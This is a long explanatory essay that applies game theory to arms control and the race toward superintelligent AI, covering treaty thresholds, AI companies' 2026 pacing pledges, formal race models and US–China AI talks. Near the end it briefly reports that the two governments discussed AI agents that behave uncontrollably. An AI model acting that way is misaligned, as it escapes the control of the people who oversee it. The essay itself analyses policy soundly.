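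Suppose five states consider a limit on missiles that works only if at least four states hold back. A state that holds back gets a payoff of 4 if the limit works and 0 if it doesn't. A state that arms gets 2 either way, just as a hare is worth the same whatever the other hunters do.

| Other states holding back | Payoff for holding back | Payoff for arming |
|---|---|---|
| 0, 1 or 2 | 0 | 2 |
| 3 or 4 | 4 | 2 |

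This is a stag hunt with five players, in which universal restraint and universal arming are both equilibria. A state prefers restraint if at least three others hold back, and prefers to arm if two or fewer do. If exactly three states hold back, each of them sees only two others doing so and would rather arm, while each of the remaining two sees three and would rather hold back too. The outcome then depends on who moves first.

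A state that must decide before it sees what the others do should hold back if it has at least a 50 per cent chance of finding at least three partners. Suppose each of the other four states will independently hold back with probability 0.8. The chance that all four do so is 0.8⁴, or 41 per cent. The chance that exactly three do is 4 × 0.8³ × 0.2, which is also 41 per cent. The state therefore has an 82 per cent chance of finding at least three partners, so it holds back. If the limit needed all five states, the chance of finding enough partners would be only 41 per cent, and the state would arm.

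| States the limit needs | Chance of enough partners if each joins with probability 0.8 | Lowest probability at which holding back pays |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 97% | 0.39 |
| 4 | 82% | 0.61 |
| 5 | 41% | 0.84 |

Real governments watch each other, so their decisions are not independent. If all four would follow the same leader, the chance that they all join could be as high as 80 per cent.

Some states may also want to free-ride. If arming were worth 5 to a state while the other four held back, universal restraint would no longer be stable. Four states could still sustain the limit, since it would collapse if any of them left, but each would prefer to be the one that arms.

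### Treaty thresholds and escape clauses

Negotiators can protect early joiners by delaying a treaty's obligations until enough states have ratified it. In the example, a state that ratified before enough others had could keep arming and get 2 instead of 0, so it would risk nothing by going first. A high threshold gives the most protection, but it also lets a few holdouts block the treaty or demand concessions for joining.

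The Chemical Weapons Convention, which opened for signature in 1993, needed ratification by any 65 states. It entered into force in April 1997, 180 days after the 65th ratification. Neither the United States nor Russia, which had the largest declared stockpiles, was among those 65. The United States ratified four days before the convention took effect, and Russia followed in November. The convention also restricted trade in certain chemicals with states outside it, so staying out meant losing more trade as membership grew.

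The Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty of 1996 cannot enter into force until 44 named states ratify it, all of which had nuclear power or research reactors. Britain, China and Russia, among others, did not want to be bound while India, Pakistan and Israel remained free to test. India refused to sign, and the treaty is still not in force. After Russia withdrew its ratification in 2023, nine of the 44 ratifications were missing, including those of the United States and China. Even if each state had independently had a 98 per cent chance of ratifying, the chance that all 44 would ratify would have been only 0.98⁴⁴, or 41 per cent.

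The thresholds explain only part of the difference, because most governments also saw much less military value in chemical weapons than in nuclear ones. A test ban that took effect after any 65 states ratified it might have bound mainly states that never meant to test.

A threshold protects a state only until the treaty takes effect. An escape clause can then limit the damage if others cheat or leave. If extraordinary events endanger its supreme interests, a state may withdraw from the chemical weapons treaty on 90 days' notice, and the test ban treaty would allow withdrawal on six months' notice. The London Naval Treaty of 1930 had a more measured clause, which let a party build more ships if construction by a navy outside the limits threatened it. That party had to notify the others first, and they could then expand in proportion.

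If such a clause raised the payoff for holding back with too few partners from 0 to 1, a state would need only a one in three chance of success to justify holding back. A 41 per cent chance that all five would take part would then be enough. But every other state could use the clause too, which might make their participation less certain.

### Zagare's growing coalition

A threshold can reassure states in a stag hunt, but it does not remove the temptation to arm in a prisoner's dilemma. In *Multilateral Arms Races*, Zagare (2021) asks when several states facing this temptation could still stop arming. In his example with three states, each state that holds back gives up 1 and creates benefits worth 2, which all three share equally, including any that arm.

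| States holding back | Payoff to each that holds back | Payoff to each that arms |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 | – |
| 2 | 1/3 | 4/3 |
| 1 | −1/3 | 2/3 |
| 0 | – | 0 |

Arming is dominant because a state that holds back gives up 1 unit and gets only two thirds of a unit back from its own contribution. But if two states hold back while the third exploits them by arming, the two still get 1/3 each, which is better than the 0 they get when everyone arms.

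In general, let r be the benefit that one state's restraint creates for each unit it costs. If m of n states hold back, each of them gets rm/n − 1, so the group gains if

m > n/r.

With five states and r = 2, restraint by three is enough. If r is only 1.2, all five have to take part. Zagare infers that agreements among many states are most likely when the common benefit is large or states give up almost nothing by restraining themselves, as in the Antarctic Treaty of 1959.

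Once a pair has formed, it can persuade the third state to join by offering it a higher payoff. Zagare takes this step from the political scientist Norman Schofield. The third state gets 4/3 if it stays out. If it joins, the three states' total rises from 2 to 3, so the pair can give it 5/3 and still keep 2/3 each, twice what each had before. Zagare finds a similar process at the Washington conference, where Britain and the United States agreed first and then made concessions to Japan.

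Forming the pair is harder. Either member could raise its payoff from 1/3 to 2/3 by arming, so both need some other reason for restraint. Zagare suggests a shock that gives them a common threat, or a state so large that it gains from restraint even if it bears most of the burden. The payments also give states a reason to delay, because in his example the last to join ends up with 5/3 and the founders with 2/3. He considers the conditions for success "generally quite restrictive" and expects an agreement among the United States, Russia and China to be difficult.

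### What AI companies promised in 2026

In July 2026, 1,386 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a letter warning that AI could soon automate AI research and outrun human control. They wrote that every company and country was under intense pressure not to slow down alone. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for setting a deliberate pace, but did not ask their employers to slow down. A month later, Siegler observed in *Pushing or Pacing or Pulling Back From the AI Frontier?* (2026) that the race seemed to have eased, although the companies had no formal agreement.

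On 12 September, Anthropic's Dario Amodei went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), proposing three steps: independent evaluators inside each company, coordination among companies in democratic countries, and coordination with authoritarian governments. Anthropic committed only to the first. The second would include limits on the rate of progress, and Amodei wrote that parts of it would need government support.

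Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of xAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind soon expressed support for the plan. Altman also promised that OpenAI would admit independent evaluators, according to Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*. But *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* (Miller, 2026) describes the three as endorsing "variations" of the plan, so they may not have meant the same limit. President Trump rejected a slowdown, saying that "whoever wins AI wins", and the Chinese newspaper Global Times called the plan an attempt to hold China back.

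The companies then took some steps separately. NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026) reports that OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models in September, at what it called a "real competitive cost". In October, Anthropic agreed to an assessment by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. On 30 November, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed the main training run for its next model by at least six weeks, to January. The company will also wait 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using it for research aimed at making future models more capable. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* reports that he recommended a wait of 60 to 90 days for the whole industry.

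These statements differ in what they require of other companies.

| Statement | Kind | What has to happen first |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic will admit evaluators | Unconditional pledge | Nothing |
| OpenAI will admit evaluators | Pledge matching Anthropic's | Anthropic had already made its own |
| Anthropic will wait 14 days | Unconditional pledge, described as an experiment | Nothing |
| Anthropic's earlier pledge to slow down | Conditional pledge | Every rival does the same |
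| A wait of 60 to 90 days for all | Proposal for a law | Congress passes it |
| OpenAI's limits on superintelligence | Proposal for common standards | The companies agree on them |
| Altman, Musk and Hassabis back pacing | Expression of support | No specific action promised |

The description of Anthropic's earlier pledge comes from a critic's blog post, Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, which dismisses the pledge as one the company would never have to keep. The condition was demanding. If Anthropic had four rivals, each as likely to join as the states in the missile example, all four would join, and the pledge would take effect, only 41 per cent of the time. A pledge to slow down once any three had joined would take effect twice as often, but would leave Anthropic exposed if the fourth did not join.

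The unconditional pledges carry less risk of exposure because they require little sacrifice. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, considers a 14-day wait hopelessly inadequate. He supposes that dangerous capabilities are six model generations away, in which case the waits would add up to only 12 weeks, compared with 12 to 18 months for waits of 60 to 90 days.

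In Kydd's terms, a small sacrifice is also a weak signal, because a company that meant to win the race could make it too. The six-week delay was a larger sacrifice, but outsiders cannot easily check it. Tech Trenches points out that Anthropic alone knew the original date and will decide when to resume, and that it released new models on 9 November, ten days before its shares began trading. Still, the company had already disclosed a delay of more than a month in its share prospectus, where a false statement carries legal risk. Even Tech Trenches believes that some training was postponed. Amodei also acknowledged that smaller research projects continued, according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026).

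Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, hopes that steps that put a company at little disadvantage will spread by example. He describes asking new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's practices had attracted them. After a few have done so, he writes, those companies take more interest in the practice. This could push the adoption of evaluators past a tipping point, because a company that adopts them gains recruits and loses little ground. It is less likely to work for a long slowdown, where the first company to act could lose its lead. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, writes that Anthropic's effort to stay in front also encourages others to race.

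OpenAI complained in November that it was making major safety decisions without knowing whether its rivals followed comparable standards. This is the uncertainty of the stag hunt, although a company tempted to exploit its rivals' restraint could make the same complaint. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* calls for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas* reports that the company did not specify where the first limit should be set, who would verify it or what would happen to a company that broke it. Without those details, a rival cannot tell what it would give up by joining or how many others have joined.

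All these proposals call for a slower pace, and Amodei still rejects a full pause as infeasible and undesirable. His support for a slower pace is therefore weak evidence of how Anthropic would respond to a pause. Even for a slower pace, Fudenberg and Koh find in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (2026) that two companies can settle on either racing or restraint when the risk of disaster is moderate.

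### Antitrust law and the advantage of incumbents

American law makes conditional pledges harder to give. *AI Pacing Agreements*, by the law firm Holland & Knight, warns that a court could treat a joint slowdown as an agreement among competitors to restrict output. If the court found no other purpose, the agreement would be illegal however good the safety reasons were. Companies face less legal risk if they fund safety research together but set their own timetables. Each can also admit evaluators without coordinating with anyone. Acting alone is therefore safer under the law than promising to slow down if rivals do the same, which looks more like an invitation to form a cartel. Amodei suggested government mediation or a waiver of antitrust rules.

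Some critics think the aim is to create a cartel. Il Foglio's *Creating an AI cartel under the guise of geopolitics* (2026) argues that Anthropic accepted evaluators voluntarily and then asked governments to impose them on its competitors, a familiar way of raising rivals' costs. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei's AI Cartel* predicts that only large, established companies could afford to comply. It also questions the independence of evaluators, reporting that Anthropic is paying one of them, the consulting firm Accenture, $1 billion over five years.

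A company can benefit from a rule and still be right that the rule is needed. Churchill's naval holiday would have preserved Britain's lead, but it would also have stopped both fleets from growing. The objection does explain why companies that are behind might refuse. If a common speed limit would fix their place below Anthropic and OpenAI, they may prefer the race, and would then refuse no matter how many others joined. The limit could exempt smaller companies to reduce the burden on them, as long as they were too far behind to make it fail.

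A law would work like the hockey league's rule, because American companies would not have to trust each other to join voluntarily, but it would not bind companies in China. The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI’s speed?* points to a tension in Amodei's plan, which asks the United States to slow down while widening its lead over China. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* argues that the two aims are more compatible than they seem. It puts Chinese companies six to seven months behind and estimates that they would be 13 to 14 months behind if they could not learn from American models and methods. If American companies released new models later, their Chinese rivals would have less to copy. Limits on computing power would shrink the United States' lead but probably not eliminate it. If those estimates are right, restraint may not need every company in the race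 to take part.

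## Is the race to superintelligent AI a prisoner's dilemma or a stag hunt?

Critics of halting work on superintelligence usually argue that no country can risk stopping while a rival continues. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* cites the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, which warned that a moratorium in the United States alone would give China an enormous advantage. The institute pointed to the Chinese company Alibaba, whose chief executive had announced a plan to work towards superintelligence with more than $53 billion of investment.

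People who reason this way often call the race a prisoner's dilemma. Suppose holding back means not building superintelligence, and racing means trying to build it first. The race is a prisoner's dilemma only if three claims are true.

| Claim | In the games' terms | Game if only this claim is false |
|---|---|---|
| Each country would race if the other halted | T is above R | Stag hunt |
| Each country would race if the other raced | P is above S | Chicken |
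| Both prefer a mutual halt to a mutual race | R is above P | Deadlock |

The warning about falling behind supports only the claim that a country would race if its rival did. This is also true in a stag hunt and in deadlock, so the warning cannot show that the race is a prisoner's dilemma.

### The risk at which racing alone stops paying

Suppose that a mutual halt is worth 0 to each country. If a country builds superintelligence and keeps control of it, that country gains W and its rival loses L. With probability d, the country loses control and both countries lose D. If both race, each has an even chance of finishing first. The payoffs are

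T = (1 − d)W − dD

R = 0

P = (1 − d)(W − L)/2 − dD

S = −(1 − d)L − dD.

Racing alone is worse than a mutual halt if dD is greater than (1 − d)W, which means

d > W/(W + D).

If a disaster would be as bad as winning would be good, racing alone is no longer worthwhile once the risk of disaster passes 50 per cent. The threshold falls to 10 per cent if a disaster would be nine times as bad, and to 1 per cent if it would be 99 times as bad.

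A philosophy teacher published this version of the calculation online in August 2026, but the ideas are older. In *Racing to the Precipice* (2016), Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman modelled teams that give up safety to develop AI faster. The researcher Katja Grace has argued in several essays that the AI race need not be a prisoner's dilemma.

With W = 10, L = 5 and D = 90, the same two countries can be in any of the three games, depending on the risk.

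| Risk of disaster (d) | T | R | P | S | Game | Trust threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9.0 | 0 | 1.6 | −5.9 | Deadlock | None |
| 5% | 5.0 | 0 | −2.1 | −9.3 | Prisoner's dilemma | None |
| 15% | −5.0 | 0 | −11.4 | −17.8 | Stag hunt | 0.56 |
| 30% | −20.0 | 0 | −25.3 | −30.5 | Stag hunt | 0.21 |

The loser's loss, L, does not affect the 10 per cent threshold, so fear of what a victorious rival would do cannot turn this stag hunt back into a prisoner's dilemma. That fear does make restraint more fragile. At a risk of 15 per cent, increasing L from 5 to 20 raises the trust threshold from 56 to 72 per cent.

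### Would a country race alone?

Katzke and Futerman test the case for racing on its own assumptions. They argue that a system powerful enough to give one state a decisive military advantage would also threaten that state's survival if the state lost control of it. They add that superintelligence would give such an advantage only if its abilities grew extremely fast, which is also when a state would be most likely to lose control. They take no position on how likely that is.

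They also describe two other dangers. A rival might attack the project before it succeeded, which could start a war between great powers. Even if the project succeeded, whoever controlled the system might gain enough power at home to end liberal democracy.

If each of these three dangers had an independent 5 per cent chance of ruining the project, the combined risk would be about 14 per cent, above the 10 per cent threshold in the example. But this calculation treats all three as equally bad, and the decision-makers may disagree. A president who expected to control the system might welcome the extra power, and a limited attack on data centres would do far less harm than human extinction.

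Katzke and Futerman assume that states care most about survival. This implies that D is large, but not that d is, and a government must estimate both to know whether racing alone would benefit it.

Leonard Dung and Max Hellrigel-Holderbaum challenge the argument differently in *Against racing to AGI*, questioning whether the winner would gain a decisive advantage. If they are right, W is smaller. Halving it from 10 to 5 would lower the risk at which racing alone stops being worthwhile from 10 to about 5 per cent.

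A smaller advantage for the winner would probably also mean a smaller loss for its rival, which might even benefit from new medicines and cheaper goods. If the loser gained 2 instead of losing 5, both countries would prefer a mutual race to a halt whenever the risk was below 3.7 per cent. The game would be a prisoner's dilemma only between 3.7 and 5.3 per cent, rather than between 2.7 and 10 per cent as in the original example. A less decisive technology therefore makes a prisoner's dilemma less likely, but it may produce a deadlock instead.

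### Would it race against a racer?

In the basic model, a country that expects its rival to race does better by racing too, unless disaster is certain. The rival's project already exposes both countries to the risk of disaster, so joining the race changes only who is likely to win.

This assumes that a second racer adds no danger, but Armstrong and his co-authors expected competing teams to neglect safety to get ahead. Suppose that a single project has a 15 per cent risk of disaster. If a second project raised the risk above 22 per cent, a country would do better to hold back even while its rival raced. Holding back would then be the dominant strategy, and the game would be harmony. If a single project had a risk of only 5 per cent and a second raised it above 13 per cent, the game would be chicken, because each country would want to be the only racer.

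Racing is not always a government's best response to a rival that races, because the rival might be more careful if it had no competitor. But a government that held back for this reason would have to trust its rival to be more careful, and accept that the rival would probably win.

### Would both prefer a halt?

If losing would be at least as bad as winning would be good, a mutual race offers no expected gain even without a disaster, so both countries prefer a mutual halt at any risk of disaster above zero. If losing would be less bad than winning would be good, they prefer a halt only once the risk is high enough. In the example, that threshold is 2.7 per cent, and below it the countries are in deadlock.

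A mutual halt may also be worth less than 0 to some leaders. An older leader who expects superintelligence to cure the diseases of old age has no hope of those cures while the halt lasts, and may accept a risk that a younger person would reject.

### Slowing down instead of halting

In the RAND report *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) consider a milder form of restraint. In their model, one of two countries is certain to build AGI, which they define as AI that can replace human thinking in most or all economic and military tasks. Each country chooses between a baseline pace and an accelerated pace that gives less priority to reducing risk.

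The first country to build AGI gets A and the other gets B (both letters stand for payoffs here, not states). If either accelerates, both lose c, the cost of the added danger. Two countries at the same pace have an even chance of being first. A country that keeps to the baseline while its rival accelerates has a smaller chance, x. Accelerating alone therefore brings an expected gain of

(0.5 − x)(A − B).

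The game is a prisoner's dilemma if this gain is greater than c and a stag hunt, which Abraham and colleagues call a coordination game, if it is less. With A = 100, B = 20 and x = 0.3, the gain is 16, so the game is a prisoner's dilemma if the shared cost is 10 and a stag hunt if it is 25. The trust threshold in the stag hunt is the gain divided by c, which is 64 per cent here.

Deadlock cannot arise if the countries choose only once. When both accelerate, each still has an even chance of being first, but each also loses c, so both always prefer the baseline. This follows from the model's payoffs and is not evidence that real governments prefer mutual restraint.

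Deadlock can return when Abraham and colleagues extend the model to multiple rounds. In each round, AGI fails to arrive with probability p, and the countries earn returns from the less advanced AI they already have. Suppose p is 0.9, c is 25 and each country must keep its initial choice until AGI arrives. A mutual baseline that was stable in the single game would break down if accelerating alone earned a country more than 1 extra per round. If mutual acceleration earned each country more than about 2.8 extra per round, both would prefer it to the baseline. When AGI is many rounds away, commercial profits from existing AI can therefore matter more than the payoff from AGI itself.

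### When one country is ahead

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, a paper by Edward Roussel and co-authors that has not been peer reviewed, models a race in which one country starts with a lead. Each country either races, with a 15 per cent risk of disaster if it wins, or pauses, which removes the risk but slows the country down. A country that pauses can still win, so a mutual pause in this model is more like a slow, safe race than a permanent halt.

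The lead and the harm from a disaster together determine which of four situations the countries are in. Roussel and his co-authors call these preemption, trust, subversion and safe harmony. The table shows the results of their formulas for a winner-take-all race in which both countries know fairly well what it takes to win. The harm from a disaster is given in multiples of the value of a safe win.

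| Leader's chance of winning if both act alike | Preemption: both race | Trust: both race or both pause | Subversion: only the country behind races | Safe harmony: both pause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | Below 1.6 | 1.6 to 8.9 | Never | Above 8.9 |
| 73% | Below 2.8 | 2.8 to 4.3 | Never | Above 4.3 |
| 88% | Below 1.4 | Never | 1.4 to 3.6 | Above 3.6 |

If the countries are level, a mutual pause becomes stable once a disaster is 1.6 times as bad as a safe win is good. In the basic model, a risk of 15 per cent would require a disaster about 5.7 times as bad. The threshold is lower here because each country keeps an even chance of a safe win by pausing, whereas a halt leaves it with nothing to win. An estimated danger too low to justify a halt may therefore still justify a slower, safer race.

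Subversion arises only when one country has a large lead. The leader pauses because it will probably win anyway and has little reason to take risks. The country behind races because a pause would almost certainly mean losing. Reassurance from the leader would not help, because the country behind is not racing out of fear that the leader will race. A smaller prize for the winner might help. If the loser kept 30 per cent of the value of a safe win, the country behind would pause once the loss from a disaster reached 2.2, instead of 3.6.

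Uncertainty about the technology also favours a pause, because it makes a sprint less likely to decide the outcome. If the countries are level, doubling that uncertainty lowers the cost at which a mutual pause becomes stable from 1.6 to 0.8.

Roussel and his co-authors base their 15 per cent figure on surveys of AI researchers. Median forecasts of human extinction are often around 5 per cent, but between 38 and 51 per cent of researchers in a large survey saw at least a 10 per cent chance of a disaster on that scale. If the risk were 5 per cent, a mutual pause between level countries would become stable only at a cost of 2.9. The result therefore depends a good deal on the assumptions, which is worth checking because two of the authors work at the Future of Life Institute, which called for a prohibition on superintelligence in October 2025.

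### Firms that can watch each other

In these models, countries choose a policy and stick to it. Fudenberg and Koh instead let two firms change speed at any moment. Safety knowledge advances at a steady rate g, slower than the firms' top speed of 1. When the more capable firm gets ahead of safety knowledge, both firms risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits. A firm's profits grow with its own capability at rate α and shrink with its rival's at a lower rate, β. The firms are "pacing" if neither advances faster than safety knowledge.

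The outcomes the firms can sustain depend on the hazard, the rate at which a disaster threatens them while they are ahead of safety. In the simplest case, the hazard is constant and the two cut-offs are (1 − g)(α − β) and (1 − g)α. If α = 2, β = 1 and g = 0.5, these equal 0.5 and 1.

| Hazard | Which of the two patterns is an equilibrium | Most similar simple game |
|---|---|---|
| Below 0.5 | Racing | Deadlock |
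| Between 0.5 and 1 | Racing or pacing | Stag hunt |
| Above 1 | Pacing | Harmony |

If the hazard is low, both firms are better off racing, because the extra profits outweigh the danger. If it is intermediate, both would be better off pacing, but a firm that slowed down while its rival kept racing would lose ground and soon face the same danger again. If it is high, even a short period of safety is worth the lost ground, so racing at full speed is no longer the best reply to a rival that races.

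The prisoner's dilemma does not arise because each firm sees the other's progress immediately. If one speeds up while they are tied, the other can follow at once, so neither can count on a period of racing alone.

Pacing is harder to sustain if firms can keep their most advanced systems secret. Fudenberg and Koh assume a fixed delay between building a system and deploying it, during which a rival cannot see it. A firm that breaks the pace can then build a lead before its rival responds. When the hazard is intermediate, pacing survives only if the delay is short enough. With α, β and g as before and a discount rate of 3, the longest delay at which pacing survives is about seven times as long at a hazard of 0.9 as at 0.6. The independent evaluators that Anthropic and OpenAI have promised to admit could in effect shorten the delay.

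Armstrong and his co-authors had reached the opposite conclusion about openness, that teams may take greater risks when they know more about each other's progress. The two results are compatible. In the older model, each team chooses its level of safety once, so a team that learns it is slightly behind has a reason to cut corners, and its rival cannot respond. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, openness lets the rival respond. Sharing information about progress could therefore be stabilising if governments can change course quickly, and dangerous if they cannot.

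Pacing also has to begin early enough. If AI capabilities are already far ahead of safety, a pause means losing growth for a long time while existing systems remain dangerous, so firms may prefer to keep racing.

Fudenberg and Koh model firms that care only about profits, so a disaster matters to them only for the profits they would lose. If the firms also cared about the harm to everyone else, pacing would be easier to sustain. Fudenberg and Koh think their results might also apply to the United States and China, but they do not model governments.

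### A race in the laboratory

*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) tested how people behave in such a race. It paired participants recruited online as rival technology companies. Every round, each player chose either safe development, which advanced them by one step, or unsafe development, which advanced them by one and a half. A race lasted at least five rounds, with a 20 per cent chance of ending after the fifth and each later round, so its expected length was nine rounds.

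Players earned a small payoff in every round.

| | Rival chooses safe | Rival chooses unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| **Player chooses safe** | 1 | 0.6 |
| **Player chooses unsafe** | 2.4 | 2 |

A single round was a deadlock, since both players earned more from mutual unsafe development (2) than from mutual safe development (1). But the player who had advanced furthest at the end also won 100 units, worth £2, or 50 if the players tied. A player who won or tied could then suffer a setback and lose everything earned in the race. The risk rose with the share of rounds in which that player had chosen unsafe development, to a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 per cent.

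This accumulated risk can change the game. The next table gives a player's expected earnings from a nine-round race.

| Maximum risk | Both always safe | Both always unsafe | One unsafe round against a rival who is always safe |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 59 | 61 | 109 |
| 60% | 59 | 27 | 103 |
| 90% | 59 | 7 | 99 |

When the maximum risk is 10 per cent, two players who always choose unsafe development earn slightly more than two who always choose safe development. When it is 60 or 90 per cent, they earn much less, but a player can win the whole prize by choosing unsafe development once while the rival stays safe. At these higher risks, the race as a whole is a dilemma even though each round is a deadlock.

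Fernández Domingos and Han registered two predictions before collecting data, and the results supported neither. Players were not significantly safer when the maximum risk was 90 per cent than when it was 60 per cent. Their appetite for risk, measured by a choice between gambles, did not predict how often they chose unsafe development. The researchers later added the 10 per cent version, in which players chose unsafe development 64 per cent of the time from the second round on, compared with about 56 per cent in each of the other two versions.

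The exploratory analyses covered 2,888 decisions by 338 participants. In one of them, the odds that a player would choose unsafe development were about 2.4 times as high if the rival had just done so. Players who began with an unsafe choice also tended to make more of them later. The evidence for the effect in the paper's title is weaker. When both players had just chosen safe development, those who were ahead took fewer risks than those behind, but this difference was statistically significant only in the version of the analysis that accounted for first-round choices. Fernández Domingos and Han caution that these patterns do not establish what caused the players' choices.

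Players followed their rivals' unsafe choices even though each round on its own was a deadlock, which is another reason not to infer a stag hunt from matching behaviour. In the theoretical models, the AI race becomes a stag hunt because a loss of control over superintelligence would hurt both sides, but in the experiment a setback hurt only the player who suffered it. The results do suggest that a danger may restrain people less than the payoffs imply. Players still chose unsafe development more than half the time when doing so throughout would have made both of them lose almost everything.

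### Why a stag hunt may still end in a race

Governments act on their own estimates of the risk, whether or not those estimates are accurate. In the example with a threshold of 10 per cent, two advisers who put the risk at 8 and 12 per cent would disagree about which game their country is in. There is no past case of superintelligence that could settle the disagreement.

Roussel and his co-authors argue that fear of losing control is growing, citing open letters, opinion polls, the 2023 summit at Bletchley Park and the AI safety institutes that governments then founded. These are good evidence that more people take the danger seriously. But a voter who tells a pollster that AI threatens humanity has not said how likely they think a disaster is, and a government can found a safety institute and still intend to win the race.

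Two governments may also disagree about the risk. If one puts it at 5 per cent and the other at 15 per cent, the first has the preferences of the prisoner's dilemma and the second has those of the stag hunt. If each knows what the other believes, both will race. Abraham and colleagues exclude this case by assuming that both countries see the risks and benefits in the same way.

Each government may also think itself more careful than its rival. Suppose each puts the risk from its own project at 5 per cent and from its rival's at 20 per cent. With the same W, L and D, each values racing alone at 5, a mutual halt at 0, a mutual race at −8.5 and holding back alone at −22. Both then have the preferences of the prisoner's dilemma, even though each thinks the other's project would be dangerous enough to make restraint worthwhile. Evidence that superintelligence is dangerous in general might not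 change this, because each government would need evidence that its own engineers could fail.

Even if both governments agree that the risk is 15 per cent for everyone, mutual racing remains an equilibrium. Each will race if it thinks the other is less than 56 per cent likely to hold back. Inspection could make each more confident that the other will hold back, if it worked well enough.

Progress in safety research could also undo a halt. Suppose two countries have stopped because both put the risk at 15 per cent, and new research lowers it to 5 per cent. The stag hunt becomes a prisoner's dilemma, in which each country gains by racing alone, so both race unless they can punish a breach. Although the technology has become safer, each then expects a payoff of −2.1, compared with 0 under the halt.

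## Do the United States and China prefer an AI agreement to a race?

The United States and China could both want one AI agreement and both reject another. At least four agreements are possible, and each would require a different kind of restraint.

| Bargain | Holding back | Defecting |
|---|---|---|
| Halting superintelligence | Not building AI that greatly exceeds human abilities | Trying to build it first |
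| Limiting military AI | Leaving major military decisions to people | Letting machines make them |
| Sharing safety information | Telling the rival about serious incidents and testing methods | Keeping them secret |
| Restraining the contest for leadership | Giving up measures meant to put one country ahead, such as chip controls | Keeping or tightening them |

The US government's terminology makes these bargains easy to confuse. Frudd (2026) reports in *Trump And Xi Agreed AI ‘Should Not Be Allowed To Be Autonomous’* that the Trump administration now calls all AI "super intelligence", or SI. The "SI Dialogue" the two countries announced in September 2026 is therefore about AI in general, not a halt to superintelligence.

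### The case for deadlock

American leaders often talk as if they would rather race than agree. The government's AI Action Plan of July 2025 is titled *Winning the Race*. On 26 September 2026, the day after the White House announced the dialogue, Trump said that the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes" (CBS News, *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*, 2026). In November, he rejected global regulation at a summit in Shenzhen while Xi called for cooperation on safety (Euronews, *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation*, 2026). Scott Bessent, the treasury secretary and Trump's lead official on China, said a day later that the United States "must stay ahead".

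Frudd reports that Trump was open to "reasonable" rules, but "not if it's going to destroy trillions of dollars of value". Trump was objecting to the cost of restraint itself, whereas American defence officials in 1955 objected to the risk of cheating. If an agreement would cost the United States more than it was worth even when China complied, inspections would not make it worthwhile. American companies have also committed hundreds of billions of dollars to AI, which gives investors a reason to oppose any limit that would reduce their returns.

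American policy fits the rhetoric. The most advanced chip that Chinese companies can buy under licence is Nvidia's H200, a second-tier model, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. On 16 November, three days before Trump met Xi in Shenzhen, the Commerce Department also restricted Chinese companies' rental of advanced chips in data centres abroad. Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says* reports that the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the rule. Bessent was thus negotiating with China about AI safety while his department, the Treasury, tried to limit China's computing power.

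China is trying to do without American chips. According to Graylin's *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race*, its government requires companies to seek approval to buy the H200 and has pushed leading laboratories to adapt their models to domestic chips. After Trump's visit to Beijing in May, CSIS's *Unpacking President Trump's Visit to China* (2026) interpreted Xi's talk of "strategic stability" as a way to buy time and forestall new tariffs and export controls. On this view, neither government wants to end the contest, and each talks about safety to protect its own position.

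### The case against deadlock

Both governments have repeatedly acknowledged shared dangers. In 2023, they signed the Bletchley Declaration, which warned that advanced AI could cause catastrophic harm and that people might fail to control it. In November 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that people should keep control of decisions to use nuclear weapons.

Trump's officials were also talking to China about AI before he refused to slow AI development. Bessent met Vice Premier He Lifeng in September to discuss trade and AI. China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) described the exchanges as candid and constructive, and CNA's *US Treasury chief says meeting with China on trade, AI 'very successful'* (2026) reported that Bessent called them "very successful". The Arabic-language news site Arab48 (2026) reported that the risks under discussion included AI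 agents that behave uncontrollably and cyberattacks by non-state groups. Neither country gains from these dangers, whichever is ahead in AI.

On 25 September, the White House said that the two countries had set up a dialogue "to exchange views on risks and benefits related to SI [super intelligence]" and would create a channel for reporting incidents. China's State Council confirmed both points the next day in almost identical words, according to the texts quoted in ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). The statements differed mainly in terminology. The White House claimed that both countries had agreed to say "super intelligence", according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026), but the Chinese statement kept the term "AI".

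On 10 November, Bessent said he expected the two sides to use the dialogue to share methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgment in command (The Straits Times, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). He also wanted to prevent misunderstandings between the two systems, but warned that American and Chinese interests would not always coincide.

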